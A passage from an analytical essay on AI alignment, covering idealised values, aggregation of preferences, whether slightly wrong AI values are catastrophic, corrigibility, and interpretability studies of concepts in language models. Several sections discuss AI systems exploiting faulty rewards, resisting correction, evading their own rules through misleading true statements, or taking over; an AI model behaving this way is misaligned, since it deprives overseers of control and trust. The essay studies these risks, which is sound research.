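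Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that no single adviser may be able to appreciate every life open to a person. A woman who has lived as a soldier might be unable to experience a nun's life as a nun would. If her adviser has to sample both lives, the adviser's verdict could depend on which life comes first.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to what a very powerful AI should do. He imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. There is a sense in which Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his "volition". The AI would work out what humanity would want if people:

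- knew more, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond;
- thought faster, so that someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks sees the simple method they would have found after another week;
- were more the people they wished they were;
- had grown up further together, because people's views develop through contact with others.

Yudkowsky explains the third condition with the example of Fred, who decides to kill a man called Steve. Fred says his reason is that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

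The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes were predictable and agreed with one another. Yudkowsky names three possible obstacles. "Spread" means the result is unpredictable, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" means self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse the banana if they had it and complain if they didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. For example, a distant future self might value cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody today could understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

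Under Yudkowsky's proposal, if people's extrapolated wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI should stop or ask its programmers instead of guessing. He allows that humanity may turn out not to want anything coherent. He also thinks it unlikely that there is one grand theory of morality for everyone to discover, and expects that people will have to settle some questions by deciding, which sounds more like creating values than recalling ones they already hold.

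He meant the proposal only as a starting point, from which the AI would work out what should replace it. He accepted that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different end points, each the best by its own standard, and didn't mind as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. This may be sensible engineering, but it is awkward for Wentworth, because if there are several stable end points, "what people are revising towards" refers to several targets.

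### Choosing how to reflect

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was once inclined to think that a person's values are whatever an idealised version of that person would value. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) explains why he came to doubt that people can simply defer to this standard. If programmers had written "maximise paperclips" into a robot, they could make it cleverer and check that its goal had not changed. But Carlsmith assumes, like Steiner, that people have no such line of code. Their values are then whatever the idealisation produces, so nobody can test the idealisation by checking whether it preserved them.

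One way to find out what a person values is to give them full information and see what they want. But a being that knew everything might need a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith imagines such a version of himself recommending a world of tiny mirrored machines that compute something he cannot understand. The being tells him that the computation is "kind of like happiness", though probably not conscious. He would rather have a world of happy puppies, which the being says would be a terrible mistake. It is hard to say whether the being has discovered what he values or has become someone else.

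Full information may also leave a person's conflicts unresolved. Carlsmith describes a woman called Francene who prefers New York to San Francisco for a holiday, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She can become consistent by giving up any one of these preferences, and each choice puts a different city first. No fact about the cities determines which preference she should give up.

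Francene might go by how she would *like* to resolve such conflicts, but she may be torn about that too. It is unclear why a wish about one's wishes should count for more than an ordinary wish. Yudkowsky let Fred's hope of becoming less hateful overrule his hatred, and most people would agree, but both are desires that Fred has. Francene also cannot simply adopt the method her idealised self would choose, because she would already need a method of idealisation to find out which one that self would choose. Many methods would produce people who approve of the method used on them. Someone brainwashed into loving paperclips, for example, might be glad that he was brainwashed.

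Yudkowsky's notion of distance suggests a related trade-off. After limited reflection, a person will recognise the resulting values as theirs, but many conflicts among those values will remain. Further reflection might resolve the conflicts, but the person then has less reason to accept the result.

Carlsmith grants that different methods of reflection may lead to many of the same conclusions. Few if any plausible versions of him would want to eat bricks or fill the universe with helium. But where the methods lead to different conclusions, he thinks a person has to choose which to follow, and that this choice partly creates the person's values.

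### The same arguments in a different order

A widower called Tom plans to leave 10% of his estate to strangers in need and the rest to his children. He is about to hear two arguments. The first is that a stranger's need matters as much as his children's, so he should leave strangers 60%. The second is that clever principles have so often led people astray that he should never again let one overrule what feels right to him.

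Let *t* be his trust in general principles, which starts at 0.8. The argument about strangers changes the share he wants to leave them as follows:

new share = old share + *t* × (60% − old share).

The argument against principles reduces *t* to 0 but doesn't change the share Tom leaves to strangers. If he hears the argument about strangers first, that share rises to 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 50%. He gets used to this and it comes to feel right, so he stays at 50% when the argument against principles persuades him. If he hears the argument against principles first, the argument about strangers has no effect and he stays at 10%. On an estate of £200,000, strangers get £100,000 in the first case and £20,000 in the second. Both views are settled, because with *t* at 0 he could hear either argument again any number of times without changing the share.

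Evidence about a fact can lead to the same conclusion whatever order it arrives in. Suppose Tom thinks a charity is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. A clean audit is four times as likely if it is honest, and a certain complaint is twice as likely if it is dishonest. After he hears about both, the odds that it is honest are 4 × ½ = 2 to 1, whichever he heard about first. If Tom's values were a fixed pattern and arguments were evidence about it, an ideal reasoner in his place would reach the same view whatever order the arguments came in.

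A defender of Wentworth could say that Tom is not an ideal reasoner and should consider both arguments together. But Tom would then have to decide whether the warning about principles applies to the principle about strangers, and his answer would depend on how much he already trusts principles. Two versions of Tom who differed in that trust would each think the other had reasoned badly, either by falling for a clever argument or by refusing to listen to one.

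The order in which people consider moral dilemmas can affect their judgements. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that order affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's, and also affected which general principles the philosophers then endorsed. These were quick answers to a questionnaire, though, and years of reflection might remove the effect.

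### Learning and being altered

If Tom ends up leaving half his money to strangers, he may have learned something about his values, or the argument may have given him new ones. A commenter on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* wanted a better way to tell these apart and offered three cases:

- A young child has friends with a puritan work ethic and comes to feel good about dutiful work. With parents who encouraged puzzles and discouraged that sort of work, the same child would have come to love moments of insight.
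- Someone joins a community with different politics and, a few years later, mysteriously shares them.
- Someone hears subtly wrong arguments and starts repeating claims about their own goals, which then feel rewarding because of a falsehood.

The commenter thought that ordinary standards of evidence could deal with the wrong arguments. This seems right. If a man values a diet because he wrongly believes it prevents cancer, evidence about cancer could correct his mistake.

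It may help to ask whether the newcomer would keep her political views if she knew how she acquired them. Carlsmith describes a woman whose passion for a cause comes from wanting to impress a friend, and who would reject it if she realised this. But the newcomer may also have learned something from her neighbours, such as what it is like to have a bad landlord. And by now her new politics may affect which influences she considers respectable.

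The child has no earlier, settled values by which to judge either upbringing, and would probably approve of whichever one it got. By Wentworth and Lorell's distinction between a change in values and a change in beliefs about those values, childhood has probably *formed* the child's values. As with the girl in Naples and her grammar, this does little harm to premise 1. Future influences are a bigger problem for it. Suppose a woman of thirty would adopt one set of politics if she moved to Leeds and another if she moved to Bristol, and would be happy with either. The values she is revising towards then depend on where she lives, and an AI that found her a flat would be helping to choose them.

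Carlsmith considers a test that distrusts any persuasion that would have worked whatever its message. This rules out an orator who can convince people of anything. But it also counts against most people's love of their family and home town, because they would have loved different ones if they had grown up elsewhere, and they don't usually regard that love as brainwashing. The test also misses influences that work because of their content. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may think it is dangerous, but she would find it illuminating after reading it.

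Another commenter on the Harry Potter post suggested that people learn early in life to recognise what is valuable and which changes in values are "legal". Developing sexual desire at puberty would count as legal, but developing a heroin addiction would not. This fits ordinary judgements well. But if people learn these rules in childhood, partly through reward, the dutiful child and the puzzle-lover may have learned different ones.

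### From one person to many

Even if reflection led each person to a single answer, people might reach different answers. Wentworth set such disagreements aside in 2020. Yudkowsky had some hope that reflection would reduce them, because many rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have. He also pointed out that hatreds between groups tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. His later post *What I Think, If Not Why* describes the aim as combining the states that the whole species' reflection might settle into, then finding what has the most coherent support among them.

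Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), part of the "Better Futures" essay series, is more doubtful. It accepts that some moral disagreements are really about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But much of today's agreement concerns things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that people should get what they want can both support a new hospital. With far more advanced technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss, in which people hardly want anything, and the second would see little value in that.

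Forethought also compares people who have done little moral reflection to walkers who have just set off from the same spot. Two walkers whose directions differ by ten degrees are less than two metres apart after ten metres but about 17 miles apart after a hundred miles. The comparison assumes that nothing draws them back together. If both were looking for the same village, a longer walk would give them more time to find it.

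Whether reflection would lead people to the same values depends partly on what values are. If there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes, reflection might lead people to the same beliefs, though Forethought suspects that many of them would find the truth too strange to act on. If a person's values depend on their own reflection, as on Wentworth's account, there is less reason to expect agreement. Even two people who both wanted to maximise pleasure would still have to agree on which experiences are best, including some that no human has had. People may also refuse to follow their reflective selves. For example, a man might suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection he would no longer put his wife's interests above a stranger's, but still buy her a birthday present.

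The best historical evidence for convergence is survey data showing that values in industrialising countries have moved in a broadly similar direction. Forethought notes that this could be due to trade, the needs of modern economies, or which countries happened to become powerful. Any of these could stop making values more alike if machines did most of the work.

If Ann and Ben would reach different values on reflection, a machine aimed at Ann's values is on the right side of the divide for her and the wrong side for him. There is then a separate divide for each person, or at least for each group whose members would reach the same values. A machine that filled the universe with helium would presumably be on the wrong side of every divide, but "systems that optimise human values" would no longer describe a single class of machines.

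Combining people's values into one target requires a rule, and each person reflecting separately does not produce one. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat have each thought carefully about a holiday, and each has consistent preferences.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | New York | San Francisco | Los Angeles |
| Ben | San Francisco | Los Angeles | New York |
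| Cat | Los Angeles | New York | San Francisco |

Two of the three prefer New York to San Francisco, two prefer San Francisco to Los Angeles, and two prefer Los Angeles to New York. By majority vote, the group has the same circular preferences as Francene. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

In Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong and clear preference of 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled preference of 60%. He considered serving each person's volition separately, but thought this would permanently fix the programmers' rules about who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. With a collective process, humanity could still choose a more individual one later. He admitted that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish on reflection, they might use the collective process to vote to exclude the other 20%.

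People who never agree could also trade. In Forethought's example, most people want a comfortable, familiar utopia, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade works less well between people who want all the same resources for different purposes. One side might also use threats to force concessions from the other.

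Suppose Ann and Ben would each rate a future at 1 if a machine optimised their own values, 0 if it optimised the other's, and 0.9 if it carried out a bargain between them. By Wentworth's standard, the machine that carries out the bargain is aimed at neither person's values. But both would choose it over a coin toss to decide whose values the machine optimises, which is worth only 0.5 to each of them on average.

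## Whether a near miss counts as a miss

The machine that carries out Ann and Ben's bargain is aimed at neither person's values, yet both rate the result at 0.9. If most systems on the wrong side of Wentworth's divide did this well, few people would care which side a system was on. The claim about outcomes is that a powerful system that narrowly missed human values would do far worse.

A system with "slightly wrong" values might have the right concerns in the wrong proportions, lack one concern, or pursue something extra that nobody wants.

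### Food and water

Suppose a machine has a budget of 100 to spend on food and water for a remote research station. Each is useless without the other, so the value of spending *x* on food and *y* on water might be √(*x* × *y*). If it were buying books and concert tickets instead, each would be worth having alone, so the value might be √*x* + √*y*.

| Split | Food and water, √(*x* × *y*) | Books and concerts, √*x* + √*y* |
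| --- | --- | --- |
| 50/50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 60/40 | 48.99 | 14.07 |
| 90/10 | 30 | 12.65 |
| 99/1 | 9.95 | 10.95 |
| 100/0 | 0 | 10 |

An even split is best in both cases. A machine that splits the money 60/40 values the right things in slightly wrong proportions, and loses about 2% of the value at the research station and even less with the books and concerts. If a machine gives no weight to water, everyone dies of thirst, while one that gives no weight to concerts still achieves 71% of the best result. These percentages would be the same with a budget of a billion, so greater power doesn't by itself turn a mild error into a disaster.

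The harm therefore depends on the kind of error and on how the goods combine. It also doesn't have to jump when the machine's goals change in kind. Giving water a little weight is different in kind from giving it none, but a machine that spends only 1 on water has already lost 80% of the value.

### A system that is 90% right

A system aimed at 90% human values and 10% something else won't necessarily give people 90% of what they want, because the result also depends on how much of each goal its resources can produce. Suppose a machine maximises 0.9 × *H* + 0.1 × *P*, where *H* measures how well things go for people and *P* counts paperclips. If a unit of resources can produce one unit of either, the machine spends everything on people, because 0.9 is more than 0.1. If the same unit can produce either one unit of *H* or 20 paperclips, the machine spends everything on paperclips, because 20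 paperclips add 2 to its total and one unit of *H* adds only 0.9.

Diminishing returns make mixtures of goals safer. If the machine has a budget of 100 and maximises 0.9√*h* + 0.1√*p*, where *h* and *p* are what it spends on people and paperclips, it will spend 98.8 on people and 1.2 on paperclips. Measured by √*h*, people get over 99% of what they could have had.

In an essay on whether AI systems will be too alien to be safe, Carlsmith grants for the sake of argument that extreme optimisation of long-term goals that are not exactly right would leave a world roughly worthless to people. He makes an exception for systems that also put some real weight on exactly the right goals. The exception seems correct if returns diminish or the other goal is easy to satisfy, but not if the other goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and paperclips take few resources to make.

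A different kind of 90% system acts on human values in nine decisions out of ten and on something else in the tenth. If it plans a family's dinners, the family has a bad dinner about every ten days. If it makes 20 independent decisions, any of which could ruin everything, the chance that it gets them all right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

Small errors in proportion can also be disastrous when they overvalue a means to what people want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can move on to its real goal or stay at an intermediate one, which matters only as a step towards the real goal. Giving the intermediate goal even a small reward of its own can make the agent stay there. For example, a couple might ask a machine to manage their savings to pay for trips worth 1,000 points each. A trip empties the account, which then takes 1,000 days to refill, so trips are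 worth about 1 point a day. If the machine mistakenly counts each day with a full account as worth 50 points, a twentieth of a trip, it will never book a trip.

Read strictly, premise 3 puts all these machines on the wrong side of the divide, even the one that spent everything on people, because none has exactly its owners' aims. This reading keeps the divide sharp, but it groups a machine that does just what people want with one that makes only paperclips.

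### Leaving out one thing

Yudkowsky thinks that human values, like food and water, can't easily substitute for one another. In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), he argued that a future not shaped by a detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". He feared a dull galaxy, but had no objection to one full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. A mind with nearly all human values but no sense of boredom might replay one excellent experience for ever. Another might value the *feeling* of making a discovery or helping a friend, and never do either. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, although he wasn't sure that this was possible.

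He wrote that "not every single blow will shatter all value", but that more than one possible omission would. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has pointed out that his examples are rather specific kinds of small difference. They remove one concern completely and leave the rest intact, as with the machine that ignored water. A machine that learned about boredom imperfectly might instead tire of an experience after a month, where a person would tire of it after a day.

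In the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a person cares about several features of the world, always wants more of each, and has limited resources to divide between them. The person gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of the features. The paper proves that if the robot keeps optimising until the world stops changing, every feature left out of the goal ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it and spend the freed resources on a feature in its goal.

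Their example is a service that recommends videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. The overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100, so the best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the service starts with 2, 2, 6 and 6, a total of 16, and the designers tell the robot to improve only revenue and quality. The total may rise to 20 at first, but the robot will carry on until revenue and quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which brings the total down to 14.1.

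A second theorem gives conditions under which the result can be arbitrarily bad. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one neglected feature must be able to fall far enough. Neth criticises both conditions in *Against Proxy Optimization*. In the paper's example, a world has amounts *x* of happiness and *y* of beauty, neither can fall below zero, and 2^*x* + 2^*y* can't exceed 20. A robot that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, and the damage is limited because beauty can't fall any further. If the value is the sum of the two, this outcome is worse than starting with 3 of each but better than starting with 2 of each.

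The theorem also excludes any scale of value that has a worst possible level. Both scales in the budget example have a minimum of zero, so the theorem doesn't cover the research station, even though ignoring water there loses everything. Neth proposes a simpler condition, which is that the goal leaves out something without which any possible world would be worse than the current one. Optimising such a goal will eventually make things worse than they are now. Breathable air is probably something of this kind. But Neth notes that the model doesn't cover goals that include the right features and give them the wrong weights.

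### Flaws that only a thorough search finds

Carlsmith's "An even deeper atheism" informally describes another argument for a sharp divide, which doesn't depend on any particular concern being missing. Two standards may give similar rankings of familiar options but very different rankings across the far larger range that a very powerful optimiser can search. The option that scores highest by the slightly wrong standard might then be no better, by the right one, than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the rankings diverge.

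Whether a near miss counts as a miss depends partly on how often very large errors occur. Suppose a machine rates plans for a town, and each rating is the plan's true value plus an unrelated error. The true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the errors follow the same curve, the top-rated plan out of 1,000 has a true value of about 2.3 on average, and the top-rated plan out of a billion has a true value of about 4.3. Searching more plans therefore still finds better ones on average, even though the gap between the top plan's rating and its true value also grows.

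Now suppose the ratings are exactly right, except that one plan in a million exploits a flaw and gains between 100 and 10,000 extra points. A search of 1,000 plans will almost certainly include none of these, and its winner will be worth about 3.2. A search of a billion will find around 1,000 of them, and the one with the largest bonus will win. Its true value will be close to 0 on average, the same as a plan picked at random.

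Errors like these have a "heavy tail", meaning that huge ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas worked out general conditions for both patterns in 2023. The following year, they and Adrià Garriga-Alonso studied AI models trained on human feedback. Developers often penalise such a model for straying too far from its original behaviour. The three proved that this penalty may not help if the errors have heavy tails, though errors in the reward models they examined seemed to have light tails.

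Ordinary testing could easily miss such a flaw. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* considers a case where researchers have shown that an AI's values rarely differ from people's by more than a set amount across a sample of possible worlds. In the town example, checking 10,000 random plans would reveal no problem 99% of the time. The rarity of such flaws may also be why they look harmless in weaker systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites many examples from the 2010s of agents exploiting faulty reward functions, typically with unintended but benign results.

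The heavy-tailed machine ends up with an average plan, not the worst one. The average might be tolerable if professional planners drew up all the plans, but if the machine can choose any physically possible arrangement of the town's atoms, the average arrangement contains no people.

### Futures that fall short

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that only a narrow range of futures would be "mostly great", meaning at least half as good as the best humanity could realistically achieve. They suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, such as how people treat digital minds, how they understand well-being, and how they use the resources of space. A universe of happy, free clones might lose most of its value if variety matters enough.

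In their simplest model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth averages 0.81 across the five but is worth 0.05.

Scale could matter as much as any of these factors. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what is possible.

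Forethought's definition of these fractions makes the conclusion harder to accept. A future is less than half as good as the best one only if a coin toss between the best future and extinction would be better than having that future for certain. Many people would refuse to risk a world of a hundred billion free and happy people on that coin toss, so by this definition they already think such a world is mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that their view isn't intuitively obvious, but they find it surprisingly hard to construct a plausible view on which success is easy. On one natural way of capping value, a future isn't mostly great if people put even one part in 10²² of its resources to bad use.

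*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 can never produce a future worse than nothing, although such futures are easy to imagine. Some misses would then be even worse than the model suggests. Others may be less bad. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* says that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best need not be barren, and that our own world without its suffering might be worth only a tiny fraction of what is possible. A system could therefore fall far short of the best outcome and still leave people with a world they would be delighted to live in.

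The argument also applies to futures run by humans who make no serious effort to find out what would be best. A narrow target can still be likely to be hit if people aim for it. Forethought points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers were trying to build them.

### People with slightly different values

Shah thought he could safely make some other humans God, even though they are slightly misaligned with him. If he is right, not every slight difference in values is fatal. His judgement is hard to check because nobody has ever had that much power, and the record of the people who have come closest is not reassuring.

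Carlsmith points out that the argument about slightly wrong standards would apply to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would be content with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences that had no connection to reality, and Yudkowsky considered both of these futures worthless. Carlsmith's own values might change slightly when he reads a book, so by the same reasoning he could not trust even himself next week.

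He doesn't believe this, and thinks that plenty of humans would do far better than a paperclip maximiser. One possible explanation is that humans would come to agree on reflection, but that is an optimistic guess. Carlsmith suggests another, that AI systems differ from humans much more than humans differ from each other. This is probably true, but it changes the argument, because slight differences are then not always fatal and people need to know how large a difference they can survive.

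Many human wants are also limited. A woman with power over several galaxies might use one of them for herself and her family and not mind what happened to the others. Carlsmith asks why an AI's wants couldn't be limited in the same way.

Grace has argued that machines may learn values accurately enough for small errors not to matter. In 2022 she compared values to faces. A face without a nose would be horrifying, but programs that learned about faces from examples produced convincing ones, noses included, without being given a list of features. This is good evidence that learning from examples doesn't usually omit one concern and keep the rest. It is weaker evidence about extreme optimisation, because the programs produced typical faces rather than searching for the most face-like image possible.

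### Errors that correct themselves

Yudkowsky warned in *Value is Fragile* that if certain values disappear, nothing will be left that wants to bring them back. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful about systems that start out roughly right. A system with only a rough idea of what its user wants can still work out that the user would like that idea to improve. It would then help the user to correct it, and would try to make its successors better still. In 2017 Christiano described a broad "basin of attraction" around acceptable outcomes, meaning that a system that starts anywhere in the basin should move towards what people want.

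This works for a pointer but not for a copy, such as the care system that closed Ruth's door. So Christiano's hope shows only that errors of belief are less serious in a system that wants to correct them, not that every near miss is harmless.

Wei Dai, another alignment researcher, has doubted whether such a process is reliable. The people who are supposed to correct the system can be misled, or what it shows them can distort their values. A system that reasons badly about philosophical questions might also fail to recognise its mistakes. For example, a system might start with 10 units of error, 8 from mistakes it can recognise and 2 from mistakes about what counts as an improvement. If each new version halves the first kind and inherits the second, the total falls from 10 to 6, then 4, then 3, and approaches 2 rather than 0.

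Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can correct the robot in their model by regularly giving it a new goal that mentions whichever features matter most at that moment. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, each step is an improvement. If it also leaves the unmentioned features alone, a suitable series of goals leads to the best possible state. Correction also requires that the robot not interfere with the person's ability to change its goal.

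Neth objects that the person would have to know how much each feature matters at every stage, and people use simplified goals because they don't know this. Neth also describes a more modest approach, stopping whenever things start getting worse. In the video example, the designers could stop when the total reached 20 without knowing how to calculate it, as long as they noticed the decline and could still turn the robot off.

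### Machines that are not meant to run the world

Carlsmith thinks much of this argument concerns a machine nobody needs to build. Yudkowsky distinguishes between a "sovereign", which wants exactly what people would want on reflection and can safely run the future without correction, and a "corrigible" system, which has imperfect values but doesn't kill people or take over. Carlsmith would rather build something like the corrigible system, which follows instructions safely. In his essay on what it means to solve the alignment problem, he argues that this would be enough to obtain the main benefits of superintelligence. Such systems would still have to be willing to help keep their successors safe.

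Carlsmith expects this kind of safety to tolerate more error. Suppose one system values honesty and another values "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that gave the same answers throughout its training. If both systems reject any plan that fails their concept, the second may well reject a plan to deceive people and seize power, just as the first would. Carlsmith compares this with recognising cats. A program with a slightly odd concept of a cat can still sort photographs well, but the image it rates as most cat-like, out of all possible images, might look nothing like a cat. Even if a system did search for the most "schmonest" action, that action need not involve seizing power, whereas almost any long-term goal gives a system some reason to seek more power.

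Carlsmith discusses serious difficulties with this. People will want some systems to pursue long-term results, such as making a company profitable, and those systems may look for ways round their own rules. For example, a system that refuses to lie could mislead people with true statements. Strange motives are also harder to predict in new situations, and he calls it extremely dangerous to depend on machines that have such motives and are cleverer than humans.

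Carlsmith adds that a system with *perfect* long-term values might also take over, because it could do more good that way than by leaving decisions to fallible humans. A system could therefore be on the right side of Wentworth's divide and still not leave people in charge.

### From the divide to the outcome

A difference in kind between two systems' aims implies very little about their results. If a system always picks the available option that is best by human values, another system with the same options and a different standard can at most match it by those values. But real systems make mistakes. Ruth's first care system was aimed at what she wanted, and it still began by turning her visitors away. A system aimed only at keeping its contract might have let them in on the first day if it had had better information about her.

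Showing that a near miss would be *far* worse takes several more assumptions. The error must be of a damaging kind, such as ignoring water or overvaluing a full savings account, and success elsewhere must be unable to make up for the loss. The system must also optimise hard enough, over a wide enough range of options, for the error to matter, and neither people nor the system itself must be able to correct the error in time. These assumptions could all hold for a superintelligence that pursued a fixed long-term goal and resisted correction. They are much less likely to all hold for a system that people can stop, or one that uses its values only to rule out bad actions.

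Yudkowsky now relies less on near misses. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says that with current technology "we're not likely to get that kind of close miss". He expects a system to get parts of the goal roughly right in training, and then to prefer something very different when it has more options. If so, his pessimism depends less on how fragile human values are than on how far a trained system's goals are from those values.

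## What trained AI models show

Wentworth and Shah were arguing in 2020 about systems that nobody had built. Researchers can now run experiments that look inside language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to act as assistants. Many of these experiments use small models that anyone can download, which are far less capable than the best models of late 2026. But the experiments provide evidence on whether machines form the concepts that premise 2 relies on, and on whether a trained system is aimed at any one thing, as premise 3 requires.

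### Whether different networks form the same concepts

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers that work like coordinates. Inputs that the network treats as similar end up close together. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compares networks by checking whether the same inputs are close together in each. Suppose two networks process the same 1,024 items, and we list each item's ten nearest neighbours in each network. The networks' score is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists. Identical networks score 1, and unrelated ones score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

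Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a range of tasks were more alike than those that did badly. They then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions. The language models had learned only from text, but the better they were at predicting it, the more they tended to agree with the vision models. Huh and colleagues proposed that networks with different data and purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They argued that few representations work well for many tasks at once, that bigger networks are more likely to find a good one, and that networks favour simple solutions.

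This would support the hope behind natural abstractions, that many kinds of mind will use the same concepts. But the scores between language and vision reached only 0.16, so fewer than two in ten neighbours matched, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest was noise or real disagreement. They also noted that AI researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, which could push networks towards human concepts even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Some ideas also hardly carry over from one medium to another. The sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to show in a picture, and so are many values.

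Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which bigger networks can look more alike by accident. On some measures, networks that use more numbers to represent each item score higher even if they are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to score high by luck. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, and measured how high a score chance alone could produce for 204 pairs of language and vision models. On one common measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. On a measure that compares nearest neighbours, the correlation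 stayed near 0.85. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise says that ability and similarity are linked only on the nearest-neighbour measure.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall measure that does show the trend. For each network, the measure finds the set of links with the shortest total length that connects all the items, then counts the links that two networks share. More capable models shared more links. But when the shared links also had to match closely in length, less than 6% of the agreement remained. Networks seem to be much more alike in which items they group together than in how far apart they place them.

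A larger collection of items reveals more disagreement. Among 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are roughly the closest 1%, and some may be poor matches that both networks share only because the collection has nothing better. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours among 15 million items instead, and the agreement score between a language model and a vision model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The vision model might match a photograph of a car to cars in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to captions about the same make. Pairs of language models, and pairs of vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Agreement between language and vision models held steady when the list of neighbours grew with the collection so that it always covered the closest 1%.

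Koepke and colleagues conclude that networks trained on pictures and on text learn the same broad categories but arrange what is within them differently. Longer captions helped only up to a length of somewhere between 100 and 250 words. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) also reports that agreement seems to depend on the scale of measurement.

This pattern casts some doubt on premise 2. Steiner worried that many good concepts of human values agree about ordinary cases but differ in the details, so a machine that shared only our broad categories could pick any of them. Language models have some advantage here, because they learn from what people write. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) compared models trained separately on English, Chinese and French, and found that they had similar representations, especially in their middle layers. It also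 used these models to predict brain activity in people listening to a story. A predictor fitted to speakers of one language worked for speakers of another who heard the same story. So a machine may be able to learn much of what people understand from a story through text alone, though understanding a story involves much more than values.

### Moral concepts inside language models

Researchers looking for moral concepts in models often use Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that moral judgement draws on several partly separate concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues searched for these five concerns in 14 models. For each concern, they averaged a model's internal state over short stories about that concern, such as stories of cruelty for care, and subtracted the average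 for other stories to get a direction in the model's internal space. They then tested whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with the concern lay further along that direction than comparison posts did.

In all seven models that had only learned to predict text, each of the five moral concerns had a direction in the model's internal state that separated posts labelled with that concern from comparison posts. The separation was modest. In the weakest cases, a direction ranked a labelled post above a comparison post only a little more than 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Later training as an assistant altered these directions but did not create them. It made care more distinct in one Llama model and all five concerns less distinct in one Qwen model. These concepts also affect what models say. When Yu and colleagues pushed a model's internal state along a direction, its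 answers to a moral questionnaire moved roughly in proportion in 68 of 70 cases.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, added liberty to the list of moral concepts and measured the angles between the six concepts' directions in three models from one laboratory. Their average similarity was 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Non-moral concepts built the same way averaged 0.013. The moral concepts seem to have something in common without merging into a single signal for "moral". In a dilemma where a nurse breaks the rules to spare a dying patient hours of pain, part of the model's representation came from care and authority, but most of it was specific to the conflict.

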